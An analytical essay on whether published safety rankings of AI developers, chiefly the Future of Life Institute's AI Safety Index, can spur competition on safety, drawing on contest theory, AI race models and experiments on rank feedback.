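# Can league tables make a handful of AI developers compete on safety?

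## What the AI league tables are and how they are meant to work

A safety league table of AI developers is a repeatedly published ranking of named companies, scored on how they handle the risks of the systems they build. The fullest example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its first edition came out in December 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. Stanford researchers also graded ten developers on transparency in 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that "everyone failed". Another nonprofit, SaferAI, ranks companies' written policies on severe risks.

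League tables are meant to start a race to the top, in which developers raise their standards to match or pass one another. It is far from obvious whether this can happen. The July 2026 table had only nine companies, while much of what people believe about rankings comes from settings with hundreds of schools or firms. Some of the nine may be indifferent firms, meaning that they gain or lose too little from their rank to change their conduct. All nine also scored below the rater's own standard of adequacy. The top grade was a C+, and the institute judged even the strongest performers "far from meeting adequate safety expectations".

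### Rank and grade

A league table gives each company a rank relative to the other companies and a grade against a fixed standard. A company can move up in rank only if another moves down, but all nine developers could earn a B in the same month.

A developer's rank and score can move in opposite directions. Suppose developer P scores 1.6 on a four-point scale, just behind developer Q on 1.8. If the next edition gives P 1.5 and Q 1.3, P gains a place even though its score fell, because Q's fell further. If instead P improves to 1.7 while two companies below it jump to 2.0, P drops two places. Rank also depends on which companies are included. The first FLI Index covered six developers, the summer 2025 edition seven and the latest nine, so a company can move out of last place because the institute has added a weaker one.

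How many places a company gains by improving depends on how close the other companies' scores are to its own. The Drucker Institute's *Data Questions*, a guide to its rankings of corporate effectiveness, explains that a small change in score can move a company past many others in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together, but past very few near the top or bottom. With nine companies, there may be no part of the table where scores are that close. A company well ahead of second place could let its practices slip a little and still rank first.

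Publishers tend to report rank and an absolute judgment together. Hardin (2025) headlined a press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* and added in the same headline that all the companies were still falling short. This combination may be a stronger incentive than rank alone. Knauer, Sommer and Wöhrmann ran an experiment on adding labels such as "good" and "poor" to ranks. They argue that the labels raise effort through status competition, in which people try to stand above rivals in others' esteem, apart from any direct payment. A letter grade is a label of this kind, though a table whose highest grade is C+ gives no company a clearly good label.

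### How the institute makes its index

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute used 37 indicators in six domains. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added one on safety incidents and one on military use.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, record of incidents |
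| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, stance on regulation |

The nine companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute chose them based on their models' standing on Arena, a public leaderboard, and signs of continued investment. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

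Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, such as company policies, the technical documents that accompany new models, research papers, benchmark results and investigative journalism. To fill gaps, the institute sent each company a 35-question survey on matters such as whistleblowing, external testing and the use of models inside the company. Five of the nine companies returned it. Responding to the survey is one of the indicators under information sharing, so a company can earn some credit just for doing so.

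Seven outside reviewers did the grading, most of them academics in machine learning or AI governance. Each graded the domains that fell within his or her expertise, from A+ to F, on scales that the Future of Life Institute describes as "based on absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". No fixed weights bound them, so one reviewer could treat a single indicator as decisive where another gave it little thought. The ranking appears only at the end, when the institute turns letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domains:

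overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

where each d is a company's average grade in one domain. The formula has a consequence for anyone trying to climb. A full letter's improvement in one domain, say from D to C, adds only about 0.17 to the overall score, while neighbouring steps on the letter scale lie 0.3 or 0.4 apart. A company could overhaul one whole area of its safety work and see the same overall letter next time. The six domains also count equally although they differ in size, so the four indicators on existential safety carry as much weight between them as the ten on information sharing.

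The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, a limitation it calls "significant" given the stakes. It also cannot assess how well a developer guards its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft, because companies rarely publish this information. It acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture, and that the benchmarks it uses for current harms probably understate them.

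The reviewers' own views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the absolute grades with some care, but it matters less for the companies' ranking unless a reviewer is harsher on some companies than on others.

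### From publication to a rival's reply

The raters want their tables to give developers more reason to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), warns that "competitive pressures can incentivize a race to the bottom" and presents the expert panel as a way "to improve incentives". The full report for that edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), expects the improvement to come from making practices "more visible and comparable". At the launch of the first edition, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the panel, told Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, that such projects can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". A co-founder of the newest entrant, Gray Swan, a startup that tracks how AI models behave under attack, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker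 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Spelled out, the reasoning has six links:

1. The rater publishes the table.
2. People whose opinion matters to the companies pay attention to it.
3. A company comes to care about its place.
4. The company changes its practice.
5. Reviewers see the change and its score rises.
6. A rival replies with a change of its own, and the round begins again.

Publishing a league table and getting press attention for it is the easy part. The page for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists a TIME article, published the day after the launch, about which AI companies were the safest and least safe. An IEEE Spectrum headline a day later said that the leading companies had got "lousy grades". The Financial Times, The Economist and Reuters covered later editions. This coverage does not show whether customers, job candidates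 or legislators changed their opinion of any company, and those are the opinions a company would have to fear.

The third link in the chain fails when a firm doesn't care how it is ranked. The Ethical Trading Initiative says benchmarks of companies' human-rights records work by rewarding the brands of leaders and endangering those of laggards, and that their effect is less clear on companies with no public brand to manage. IHRB, the Institute for Human Rights and Business, conceded that a third of the 98 companies in the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark "clearly do not feel sufficient external pressure" to justify responding or improving. An AI developer could be in the same position, for example because its buyers choose on price and performance, or because its home government matters far more to it than a foreign nonprofit does. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in 2025 that it was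 scoring Chinese firms on norms of self-governance and disclosure that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

Poor absolute grades for every company weaken the fourth link. A company already in first place can't improve its rank, so only the grade can motivate it to do better, and that motivation may be weak if a good grade looks out of reach. In an experiment with 352 participants, Huesmann found that adding a threshold to a ranking raised effort only among people capable of passing it; the others worked no harder, and some reduced their effort. A fine-grained ranking that covered the whole range of results produced the most effort overall, which is encouraging for the institute because its scale has thirteen letter grades. A developer with a C+ can aim for a B- even if an A seems unattainable. But even if every company moved up one grade, the result might still fall well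 short of what the reviewers consider adequate.

The effort a change takes matters at this link too. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers each company ways to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the suggestions fit that description, such as publicising a whistleblower policy. But the institute also makes larger demands. It wants Anthropic to restore a commitment to pause development, and OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override an internal safety group. A company that wants a better place with the least effort will start by publishing policies.

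The fifth link depends on disclosure, so the index's limits apply here too. A developer gains nothing from security improvements that reviewers cannot see, and it may gain from publishing a good policy that it ignores, at least until somebody leaks this. A rising score is therefore not very strong evidence of better practice.

The remaining step is the rival's response, where the small number of firms matters most. The institute tries to provoke this response. In summer 2025 it told four developers to publish their whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI’s transparency standard", and told xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Sharkey and Bromley's study of environmental ratings separates the direct effect of a rating on the firm that receives it from an indirect effect that depends on what share of the firm's peers are rated. Their argument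 for the indirect effect assumes the direct one, because peers have nothing to react to if rated firms do not respond.

If a few firms in a field of several hundred ignore the table, the others still have plenty of rivals to compete against, but in a field of nine, the firm that ignores it may be the one competitor a developer watches. A small field has the advantage that each company can closely follow what all the others publish. But rivals can also lower their safety standards in response to each other. Some developers' safety frameworks now contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply a comparable one. The publisher's panel concluded in July 2026 that this conditional approach encourages "a collective race to the bottom, rather than to the top", and it called for outside verification and a minimum standard of practice in addition to the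 table.

### Who moves?

Underneath the six links lies a disagreement about which companies respond to being ranked.

One view is that status competition motivates companies at almost every rank. The leader wants to stay first, the last company wants to move up, and everyone between has a neighbour to pass. On this view a short table helps, because coming ninth out of nine is more conspicuously humiliating than coming 400th out of 900. Mark Wilson, chief executive of the insurer Aviva, made the general case when the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark appeared, calling competition "a beautiful thing when it is used to do good" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark sparks competition among companies to improve*). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and took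 the growing number of companies that answer it as a sign "that they care". But Tegmark is judging his own organisation's product, and answering a questionnaire is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

The rival position is that rankings mainly influence firms in the middle of the table. It draws on an old idea in sociology, that conformity is highest among those of middling status. Members at the top can deviate safely because nobody doubts their standing. Those at the bottom have little standing to lose and may stop seeking approval, while those in the middle can still gain or lose acceptance. Some evidence on ratings fits the claim about those at the bottom. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings in Canada, found that firms singled out for criticism became less likely to adopt the recommended practices when their profits were also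 disappointing. INSEAD Knowledge quotes an interview in which one chief executive in that position complained that the rating system was "out to get us".

A third pattern, in which the leading firms are the ones that improve, does not fit easily with either position. Reuters Events, reporting on a later round of the human-rights benchmark, saw a race to the top, but only among a small cluster of leaders. Most companies had "barely left the starting line".

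The two positions imply different results for AI developers. If status competition works throughout the table, grades should rise at both ends, and a leader should improve most when a rival comes close. If it works only in the middle, the companies there should climb while those at the top and bottom stay roughly where they are. The July 2026 table had three companies in its leading group, three with failing grades and three in between. The panel described four developers as racing hardest toward the capability frontier, and three of them were in the leading group, where a ranking would have little effect if the second position is right.

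## Theory: what contest models predict for a few unequal firms

In the economic theory of contests, a leading firm's effort to stay first depends mostly on how much the second-place firm wants to replace it. The number of firms also matters, but less than one might expect.

### The Tullock contest

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a contest in which one firm wins the prize and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total effort. A firm that supplies 30 of every 100 units of effort has a 30% chance of winning, and losers don't get their effort back. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the version with several contestants who may value the prize differently.

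For a league table, the prize is first place, and V is what first place is worth to a firm, perhaps through easier hiring or friendlier regulators. Effort is what the firm spends on safety, in the same units as V. A firm that makes effort x while all firms together make X can expect to gain

V · x/X − x

It adds effort until one more unit brings in only one more unit of expected prize. When every firm has done this and none wants to change its choice given what the others are doing (a Nash equilibrium), the total effort of the m active firms is

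X = (m − 1) / sum(1/V)

where the sum runs over the active firms, and each of them puts in X(1 − X/V).

A firm with V no greater than X makes no effort, because its first unit would give it about a 1/X chance of winning, worth V/X, which is no more than the unit costs. We can find the active firms by ranking all firms from highest V to lowest and adding them one at a time until the next firm's V no longer exceeds the total effort of those already added.

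| What first place is worth | Active firms | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to all nine firms | 9 | 9.9 | 88.9 |
| 100 to three firms, 10 to six | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 100 to both of two firms | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 to one firm, 20 to another | 2 | 13.9 and 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 100 to one firm, 10 to eight | 9 | 8.9 and 0.1 | 9.9 |

When six of the nine firms lose interest, total effort falls by only a quarter, because the other three more than double theirs. Each of the three now has a one-in-three chance of winning instead of one in nine, so it gains more from effort. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) gives the effort per firm as (n − 1)/(n²c) for n equal firms, a prize of 1 and a cost of c per unit of effort. This is highest with two firms and falls steadily as n grows. So a table of nine firms, or even three, can still produce real competition.

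The leader makes less effort when it has no close, interested rival. A firm that values first place at 100 makes an effort of 25 against an equal but only 13.9 against a firm that values it at 20. Returning to 25 would raise its chance of winning only from 83% to 90%, a gain worth 6.7 for 11.1 of extra effort. If a third firm that also values first place at 100 joined, the original leader would return to 25 and the firm that values it at 20 would drop out. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) shows more generally that an extra contestant raises total effort relative to the prize but may push any one contestant's effort up or down.

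In this model, whether a firm competes depends on how much it values first place relative to its rivals. A firm that values first place at 10 makes no effort against rivals that value it at 100, but nine firms that all value it at 10 would each put in about one unit of effort. An AI developer may therefore ignore a safety table that it would like to do well in, because other developers care much more about coming first.

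Total effort may also be the wrong measure. If the worst harm comes from the least careful developer, hard work on safety by three firms does little to make up for the other six doing none.

A rater could try to keep the weaker firms competing. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) looks for the scoring rule that draws the most total effort from unequal contestants. The best rule favours weak contestants, leaves out some very weak ones, and always keeps at least three active. In the example of firms at 100 and 20, suppose each unit of the second firm's effort counts five times. Its effort then rises from 2.8 to 5, and the leader's rises from 13.9 to 25 because its lead is no longer safe. But a safety index could hardly adopt this rule, because it would give two developers equal scores when one had done a fifth of the other's safety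 work. An extra award for the most improved developer would be a milder way to help weaker firms, and it would leave the grades accurate.

### Changing the rule for winning

These predictions may not all hold if a raffle is the wrong model. First place in the FLI Index isn't decided by a random draw, although there is some luck in which reviewers grade which domain and how they weigh the evidence.

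One assumption is that effort has constant returns, so the tenth unit earns as many tickets as the first. Safety work may instead have increasing returns, since a developer might need a whole research team before reviewers see anything worth a higher grade. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) finds that with increasing returns, a firm's effort can drop from a substantial level straight to zero as competition stiffens, whereas with constant or diminishing returns it shrinks to zero smoothly. Within a certain range of total effort, whether a firm takes part also depends on which other firms do, so two fields of nine similar developers could end up with different firms competing. This makes predictions about a particular small table rather fragile.

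A different rule for winning can remove competition altogether. Franke and colleagues restate an earlier result that at least two firms are always active in the Tullock contest, because a lone firm would cut its effort to almost nothing and another could then beat it with little effort. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) points out that firms drop out only when there are at least three contestants. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* studies a rule under which the chance of winning depends on the difference between efforts rather than their ratio, as in Tullock's. If luck plays a large part in the result, at most one firm makes any effort. As luck fades and the highest effort becomes nearly certain to win, at least two firms raise their effort up to what the prize is worth to the second-keenest firm, and the others eventually drop out. The leader's effort then depends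 on how much the runner-up values the prize, as it does in Tullock's contest, so that result survives the change of rule much better than the guarantee of two active firms.

Both rules also assume a single kind of effort, but the FLI Index has six domains and 37 indicators, so a developer could compete on information sharing and abandon existential safety. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) calls multidimensional contests understudied when the players are unequal, and its own model has only two players, who fight several separate battles at once.

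### When status is the prize

In the raffle, only first place is worth anything. In *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007), contestants care about every place. An organiser sorts them by effort into status categories, as a museum sorts its donors, and each contestant's reward is the number of contestants in lower categories minus the number in higher ones. If nine firms each have their own category, first place is worth +8, second +6, fifth 0 and last −8. The rewards always add up to zero, so a firm can gain status only if others lose it.

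The organiser can still raise total effort by choosing the categories well, because contestants differ in ability. The best design always puts one contestant alone at the top. Adding a second weakens the strongest contestants' reason to pull ahead, which reduces effort by more than sharing the honour increases it. Below the top, the best design depends on how ability is spread. If strong contestants are fairly common, every contestant should have a separate place. If they are very rare, the organiser should single out the winner and group everyone else together, since a rare star has little competition and needs a large reward to try hard.

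For nine firms whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula in *Contests for Status* gives a total expected effort of 24 if each firm has its own rank, 18 if the organiser only separates the top four from the bottom five, and 7.2 if it only singles out the winner. On these assumptions, a newspaper that reports only the winner would remove most of the table's effect.

In the same example, with a place for each firm, a firm's effort is eight times the square of its ability. A firm of ability 0.9 puts in about 6.5, one of ability 0.5 puts in 2, and one of ability 0.1 puts in almost nothing. This supports neither position in the dispute about which firms respond. The weakest barely respond even though every firm wants status equally, and the strongest respond most, so the response does not peak in the middle.

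But that result depends on firms knowing little about one another. Each knows its own ability but only the general spread of the others', so even a very able firm has to worry that another is close behind. After four editions of a published index, the leader has a fair idea of how far ahead it is, and if the gap is wide, it can slacken like the leader in the Tullock example. Moldovanu and colleagues also assume that all contestants value status equally, so their model doesn't cover a firm that is indifferent to it.

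Total effort rises with the number of contestants if the organiser puts newcomers in the lowest category, but it can fall if newcomers enlarge the top category. If an institute added companies until five or six shared a "leading group", belonging to it might be less of an honour.

Economists disagree about whether fine distinctions are a good idea. Moldovanu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos, who studied exam grades and found that students who care about status may work harder for broad letters than for exact marks. Dubey and Geanakoplos's main results concern grades against an absolute standard, and the students in their model choose only between working hard and not. The FLI Index combines absolute letter grades with a ranking calculated to the decimal, so neither model fits it exactly.

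Besley observes in *Status Incentives* that the status a reward conveys depends on its scarcity and on a well-defined rule "that rewards only the deserving". First place is scarce because only one developer can hold it, but that developer may have earned only a C+. If the public thinks a developer with that grade doesn't deserve first place, V may be small for every firm.

### How publication makes rivals

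All these models begin with a prize that the contestants want. Sociologists have tried to explain where the prize comes from.

AI developers can all improve their safety records at once, since one developer's whistleblower policy doesn't prevent another from having a better one. Werron and Ringel, in *Rankings*, make the same point about universities, which can all increase their research output together. A ranking turns this into a contest by presenting the results to an audience whose good opinion is assumed to be limited, so that praise for one university seems to come at another's expense. *On public forms of competition* traces the idea to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who described competition as a struggle for the favour of a third party. The audience may be largely imaginary, as long as the ranked organisations believe that somebody is watching and comparing them.

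Brankovic, Ringel and Werron (2018), in *How rankings produce competition. The case of global university rankings*, break a ranking down into comparison, numbers, a visual display such as a table, and publication. They argue that global rankings spread one idea of excellence around the world and made a reputation for it scarce. A single list might only record who already has a good name, but a list that comes out regularly turns a stable order into one in which everybody can rise or fall. *Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* (On Think Tanks, 2021), a plain account by a member of the same research group, even claims that rankings "create the race", and adds that ranked organisations can never take a break from competing because the rankings keep coming out.

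This may explain why the Future of Life Institute publishes new editions, though a single report could have listed the same failings. In the Tullock contest, repeated publication could raise the prize, V, and the leader's position is secure only until the next edition.

I would be too quick, however, to carry the whole account over to AI.

University rankings led institutions on different continents to see each other as competitors when they had hardly done so before, whereas the leading AI developers already watch each other closely. There are also only a handful of these developers. Werron and Ringel mention that the producers of a chart of technology suppliers, published by the research firm Gartner, think it works best with 20 to 25 firms and is less useful with fewer. The sociological account also gives no measure of how much effort a ranking produces, or of what kind. Werron and Ringel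 warn against mistaking a ranking's visibility for its impact, because what organisations do in private may be only loosely connected to what they show in public. Some organisations also game the measures.

The rater has interests too. *The Role of Third-Party Rankings in Status Dynamics* theorises that rankers adopt certain behaviour to keep their audience's attention and improve their chances of survival. A safety table in which the same company always came first would soon stop being news, even if it was correct.

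### Slightly ahead is enough

Suppose reviewers would regard an effort of 60 as adequate. In the example of nine keen firms, each makes an effort of 9.9, and the contest gives none of them a reason to aim for 60. Effort in the formula depends on what first place is worth and how many firms want it, not on how much safety the world needs.

Only relative effort affects the chance of winning. If all nine firms halved their effort, each would still have a one-in-nine chance and would save nearly five units, raising its expected gain from 1.2 to 6.2. The firms as a group would therefore be better off doing less, and only the temptation to overtake the others stops them. That temptation is strong in a one-off contest. But if the table is published repeatedly, a handful of firms that can observe one another might all keep their effort low without ever discussing it. This would be much harder for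 several hundred firms.

The point is clearer in a contest where the highest score always wins. If the runner-up scores 1.5 on a four-point scale, the winner gets the same prize for scoring 1.6 as for scoring 3.5. A prize for rank can't correct this, however much the firms value it. Absolute grades can, but only if somebody rewards the grade itself, for example a customer who refuses to buy from any developer graded below a B.

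### When safety costs speed

In the models discussed so far, a close rival is good for safety, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which it is bad.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

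If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is its margin in capability over the second team. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. Any more caution would let the second team overtake. The close rival that made the leader of a league table work harder on safety makes the leader of this race cut corners.

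More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. When all capabilities are public and both µ and e equal 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67% with two teams and 90% with nine. When no team knows even its own capability, the figures are 50% and 89%. More teams can lower the risk, though, if each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when µ = 5. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. Public leaderboards of model performance probably put AI developers closer to the public-information case, where this exception doesn't apply.

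The direction of these effects is more informative than the percentages, which follow from convenient choices of µ and e, and it can be combined with the Tullock contest. Franke and colleagues show that a high cost of effort has the same effect on behaviour as a low value of the prize. Suppose a developer values first place in the safety table at 100, but each unit of safety costs it five times as much because it delays a release. It will act like a developer that values first place at 20, so it may look indifferent when it is only in a hurry. If the developers closest to the frontier are in the greatest hurry, competing on safety costs the most for those best placed to do it. The competitor clauses in some safety frameworks suggest that developers have this cost in mind.

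Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. Teams could be unsure of one another's capabilities, feel more enmity toward some rivals than others, or adjust gradually instead of starting at an equilibrium as the model assumes. The model also treats the race as over once one team wins, so nothing the losers do afterwards matters, whereas actual developers release one AI system after another and can lose customers or face new laws after an accident. It doesn't include published safety scores, so we can't use it to predict whether a league table would slow the race.

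The model's most questionable assumption is that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, proposed adding a government regulator to it and suggested that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Such a need is plausible for reliability, since customers notice when an assistant deletes the wrong files. It is less plausible for precautions against rare catastrophes, which customers can't see and which the FLI Index tries to grade.

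## Experiments: how people respond to rank and to the number of rivals

Contest models rest on the assumption that firms want a high place, and are used to predict how hard each will try. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption, mostly on students, by telling people their rank or the number of rivals and measuring what they do. The results suggest that people try harder when they have fewer rivals. Findings on rank are mixed, but the most careful experiment contradicts the claim that people in the middle of a ranking respond most.

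### Ten rivals or a hundred

In *The N-Effect* (2009), Garcia and Tor asked 74 students at the University of Michigan to finish an easy eight-question quiz as fast as they could without losing accuracy. They told some students they were competing against 10 people and others 100. In both groups, the fastest 20% would get $5. The students with 10 rivals took 28.95 seconds on average, and those with 100 took 33.15 seconds.

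In most contests, a larger field also lowers each contestant's odds, which is why effort per firm falls in the Tullock contest. In this experiment the odds were the same, but the students still slowed down. Garcia and Tor's explanation is that people compete because they compare themselves with others, which is much easier with a few rivals than with a crowd. In three further studies, they asked students to imagine a contest and rate their reactions.

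| Task | Students | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quiz, seconds to finish | 74 | 28.95 (10 rivals) | 33.15 (100 rivals) |
| Imagined 5 km race, effort on a scale of 1 to 7 | 47 | 5.43 (50 runners) | 4.89 (500 runners) |
| Imagined job interview, competitive feelings from 1 to 6 | 54 | 4.43 (10 candidates) | 3.19 (100 candidates) |
| Imagined contest to add Facebook friends, motivation from 1 to 7 | 50 | 4.07 (10 entrants) | 2.00 (10,000 entrants) |

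Only the quiz measured what people did, and its result was barely statistically significant. Garcia and Tor also found that, across 22 sessions of a short reasoning test taken by 1,383 students, average scores were lower when more students turned up. American states with more crowded test centres had lower scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, but this correlation fell by about half (from −0.68 to −0.35) once they controlled for factors such as income and parents' education. Other differences between states could explain some of the remaining correlation.

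The effect has little independent support. Garcia, Tor and Schiff (2013) note in their review, *The Psychology of Competition*, that earlier studies of auctions and game shows did not separate the number of rivals from the odds of winning. The studies they cite as separating the two are Garcia and Tor's own. They also accept that something other than social comparison may contribute, such as a mistake about the odds. Students in the Facebook study thought the prize would be easier to win against 10 people than against 10,000, although a fifth of the entrants would win either way. Garcia and Tor tested statistically whether this mistake explained the effect and found that it didn't.

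The quiz's comparison of 10 and 100 rivals roughly matches the difference in size between the FLI Index, which covers nine developers, and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which covers 98 companies. So the quiz gives some reason to expect more rivalry in the shorter table. But Garcia and Tor never tested fewer than ten rivals, so we can't infer from their result whether three interested developers would compete harder than nine.

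### First, last and in between

Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, paid 306 students a flat £20, regardless of rank, to spot words in a grid and add two-digit numbers over six rounds. The students worked in groups of 17. Students in 15 of the 18 groups learned their rank after every round, while those in the other three learned only their own score. The students who learned their rank scored about 20% higher on average.

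The effect of a particular rank is harder to measure, because whoever comes first is probably good at the task and will do well in the next round anyway. Gill and colleagues avoided this problem by using ties. When two students had the same score, chance decided which one got the better rank, so a later difference between them couldn't be due to ability. They also compared students who had tied in the first round but landed in groups of different strength.

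Coming first raised a student's next score by 21% of the ranked students' average, and coming last raised it by 13%. Coming ninth or tenth lowered it by more than 10%. Students in the middle still did better than those who never learned their rank, so ranking seems to have made everyone work harder, with the smallest effect on those in the middle.

We would expect the opposite if rankings mainly motivated people in the middle. Gill and colleagues suggest that employers should compare workers in small groups, which have fewer middle ranks. By that reasoning, a table of nine companies would be a good design.

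The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall shape. Few students tied at the extremes, so the estimate for first place rests on five observations and the estimate for last place on four. A simple curve fitted across all 17 ranks shows a U, and a pattern that strong would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. When Gill and colleagues used only ties within the same group, the U remained but was no longer statistically significant.

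A different kind of experiment also finds the strongest reactions near the ends of a ranking. In *Ranks and Rivals* (2006), Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez tested what people would give up to stop a rival from getting ahead. In one of the choices, participants could take a 5% gain for both themselves and their rival, or 10% for themselves and 25% for the rival, according to *Eyeing the Competition*, a summary from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. Those near the top of a ranking tended to take the smaller, equal gain, even when they imagined deciding for a non-profit organisation. That task is closer to an executive's position than most laboratory tasks are.

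According to Garcia and colleagues, Vandegrift and Holaday replicated the effect in 2012 in a version where the more profitable option also required extra work. Similar rivalry appears near the bottom of a ranking and around any cut-off that people care about. For example, rivalry is stronger between companies 500 and 501 on the Fortune 500 list than between companies 103 and 104.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but Garcia and colleagues also cite an analysis of player trades in Major League Baseball. Highly ranked teams were less willing to trade outstanding players with each other than teams in the middle were. These were organisations making real decisions. However, a baseball team can only win if another loses, and the pattern could have other causes.

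In a table of nine, every company is within four places of first or last, and the letter grades add cut-offs. If rivalry depends on being near the top, the bottom or a cut-off, a short table may have very few middle ranks where rivalry is weak. This is a guess, because Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez took their middle ranks from long lists, such as 202nd and 203rd place. Rivalry at the top may also fade. Garcia and colleagues report that it fell dramatically in one experiment once people were no longer uncertain about who ranked higher, which fits the contest models' prediction that a leader with a secure lead will try less hard.

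### Rank feedback at work

Gill and colleagues gave the laboratory students no internet access and no other way to pass the time, so a student who lost interest in the ranking had nothing else to do. Employees usually have other work they could turn to.

Iwan Barankay, a management professor at Wharton, spent three years on a randomised trial with 1,754 furniture salespeople, which he describes in *Rank Incentives*. They all knew their sales rank before the trial started. Barankay then kept telling some of them their rank privately and stopped telling others.

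*Rank Incentives* found that sales rose by 11% when the feedback stopped, but this was only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary spread in sales. Only men changed their performance, whereas Gill and colleagues had found no difference between men and women. The salespeople sold several brands of furniture, and those whose rank was worse than they expected switched effort to other brands. When Barankay gave people benchmarks as well as their rank, they sold more than with rank alone, but not significantly more or less than people who got no feedback.

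The switching result is the most relevant to AI developers. A company that ranks badly in a safety table can put its effort into building a more capable model instead, where it may expect to rank higher. It could also shift effort within the FLI Index, towards the domains where it already scores well.

Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* reports that in a crowd-sourcing experiment where rank had no effect on pay, workers who learned their rank were less likely to come back for more work and less productive if they did. He told Knowledge at Wharton's *Ranking Employees* that people at the top think "I am already number one, so why try harder?", while people far behind may get depressed and give up. If he is right, rankings motivate people in the middle most, which is the reverse of the U-shape. But he offered this explanation in an interview, and the experiment by Gill and colleagues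 tests more directly how each rank affects effort.

Rankings have worked better in other workplaces. Blanes i Vidal and Nossol studied a firm that paid its workers by output and began, for outside reasons, to show them where they ranked in pay and productivity. Productivity rose a good deal and stayed higher. The American Marketing Association's *Do Performance Rankings Actually Motivate Salespeople* (2024) draws on field data from over 27,000 salespeople in more than 170 firms. It concludes that rankings can raise sales, but that the effect depends heavily on whether they name people and whether they also show quotas.

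Gill and colleagues list earlier studies of relative feedback that also involved pay, reputation or comparison with an average. Sixteen found that people worked harder or did better, five found that they did worse, and four found no clear pattern. Counting papers is a crude way to weigh them, but results like Barankay's seem to be a substantial minority. I therefore expect a ranking to raise effort more often than not, with a real risk that people put their effort elsewhere instead.

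### Getting ahead by other means

People can also raise their rank by sabotaging a rival's result or inflating their own. Charness, Masclet and Villeval studied both in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014). According to Gill and colleagues, rank feedback substantially raised average performance in that experiment too, even with flat pay. So the more competitive the participants are, the more reason a rater has to check how they got their scores.

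Garcia and colleagues describe two experiments by Poortvliet that show where this behaviour is most likely. In the first, participants learned that they had come 4th, 51st or 96th out of 100 on a survival exercise, and then dealt with someone one place below them. Those who cared about outperforming others were less willing to share information when they ranked near the top or bottom than when they ranked in the middle. In the second, participants could harm the other person's performance, and the same pattern appeared. People who mainly wanted to improve their own skill were less competitive near the bottom but remained competitive near the top.

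An AI developer can hardly lower a rival's safety grade, but it can inflate its own by training a model to do well on the benchmarks the index uses. The finding about information is more worrying, because a close contest for first place could make developers less willing to share what they know about dangerous behaviour in their models. The FLI Index partly guards against this by grading information sharing.

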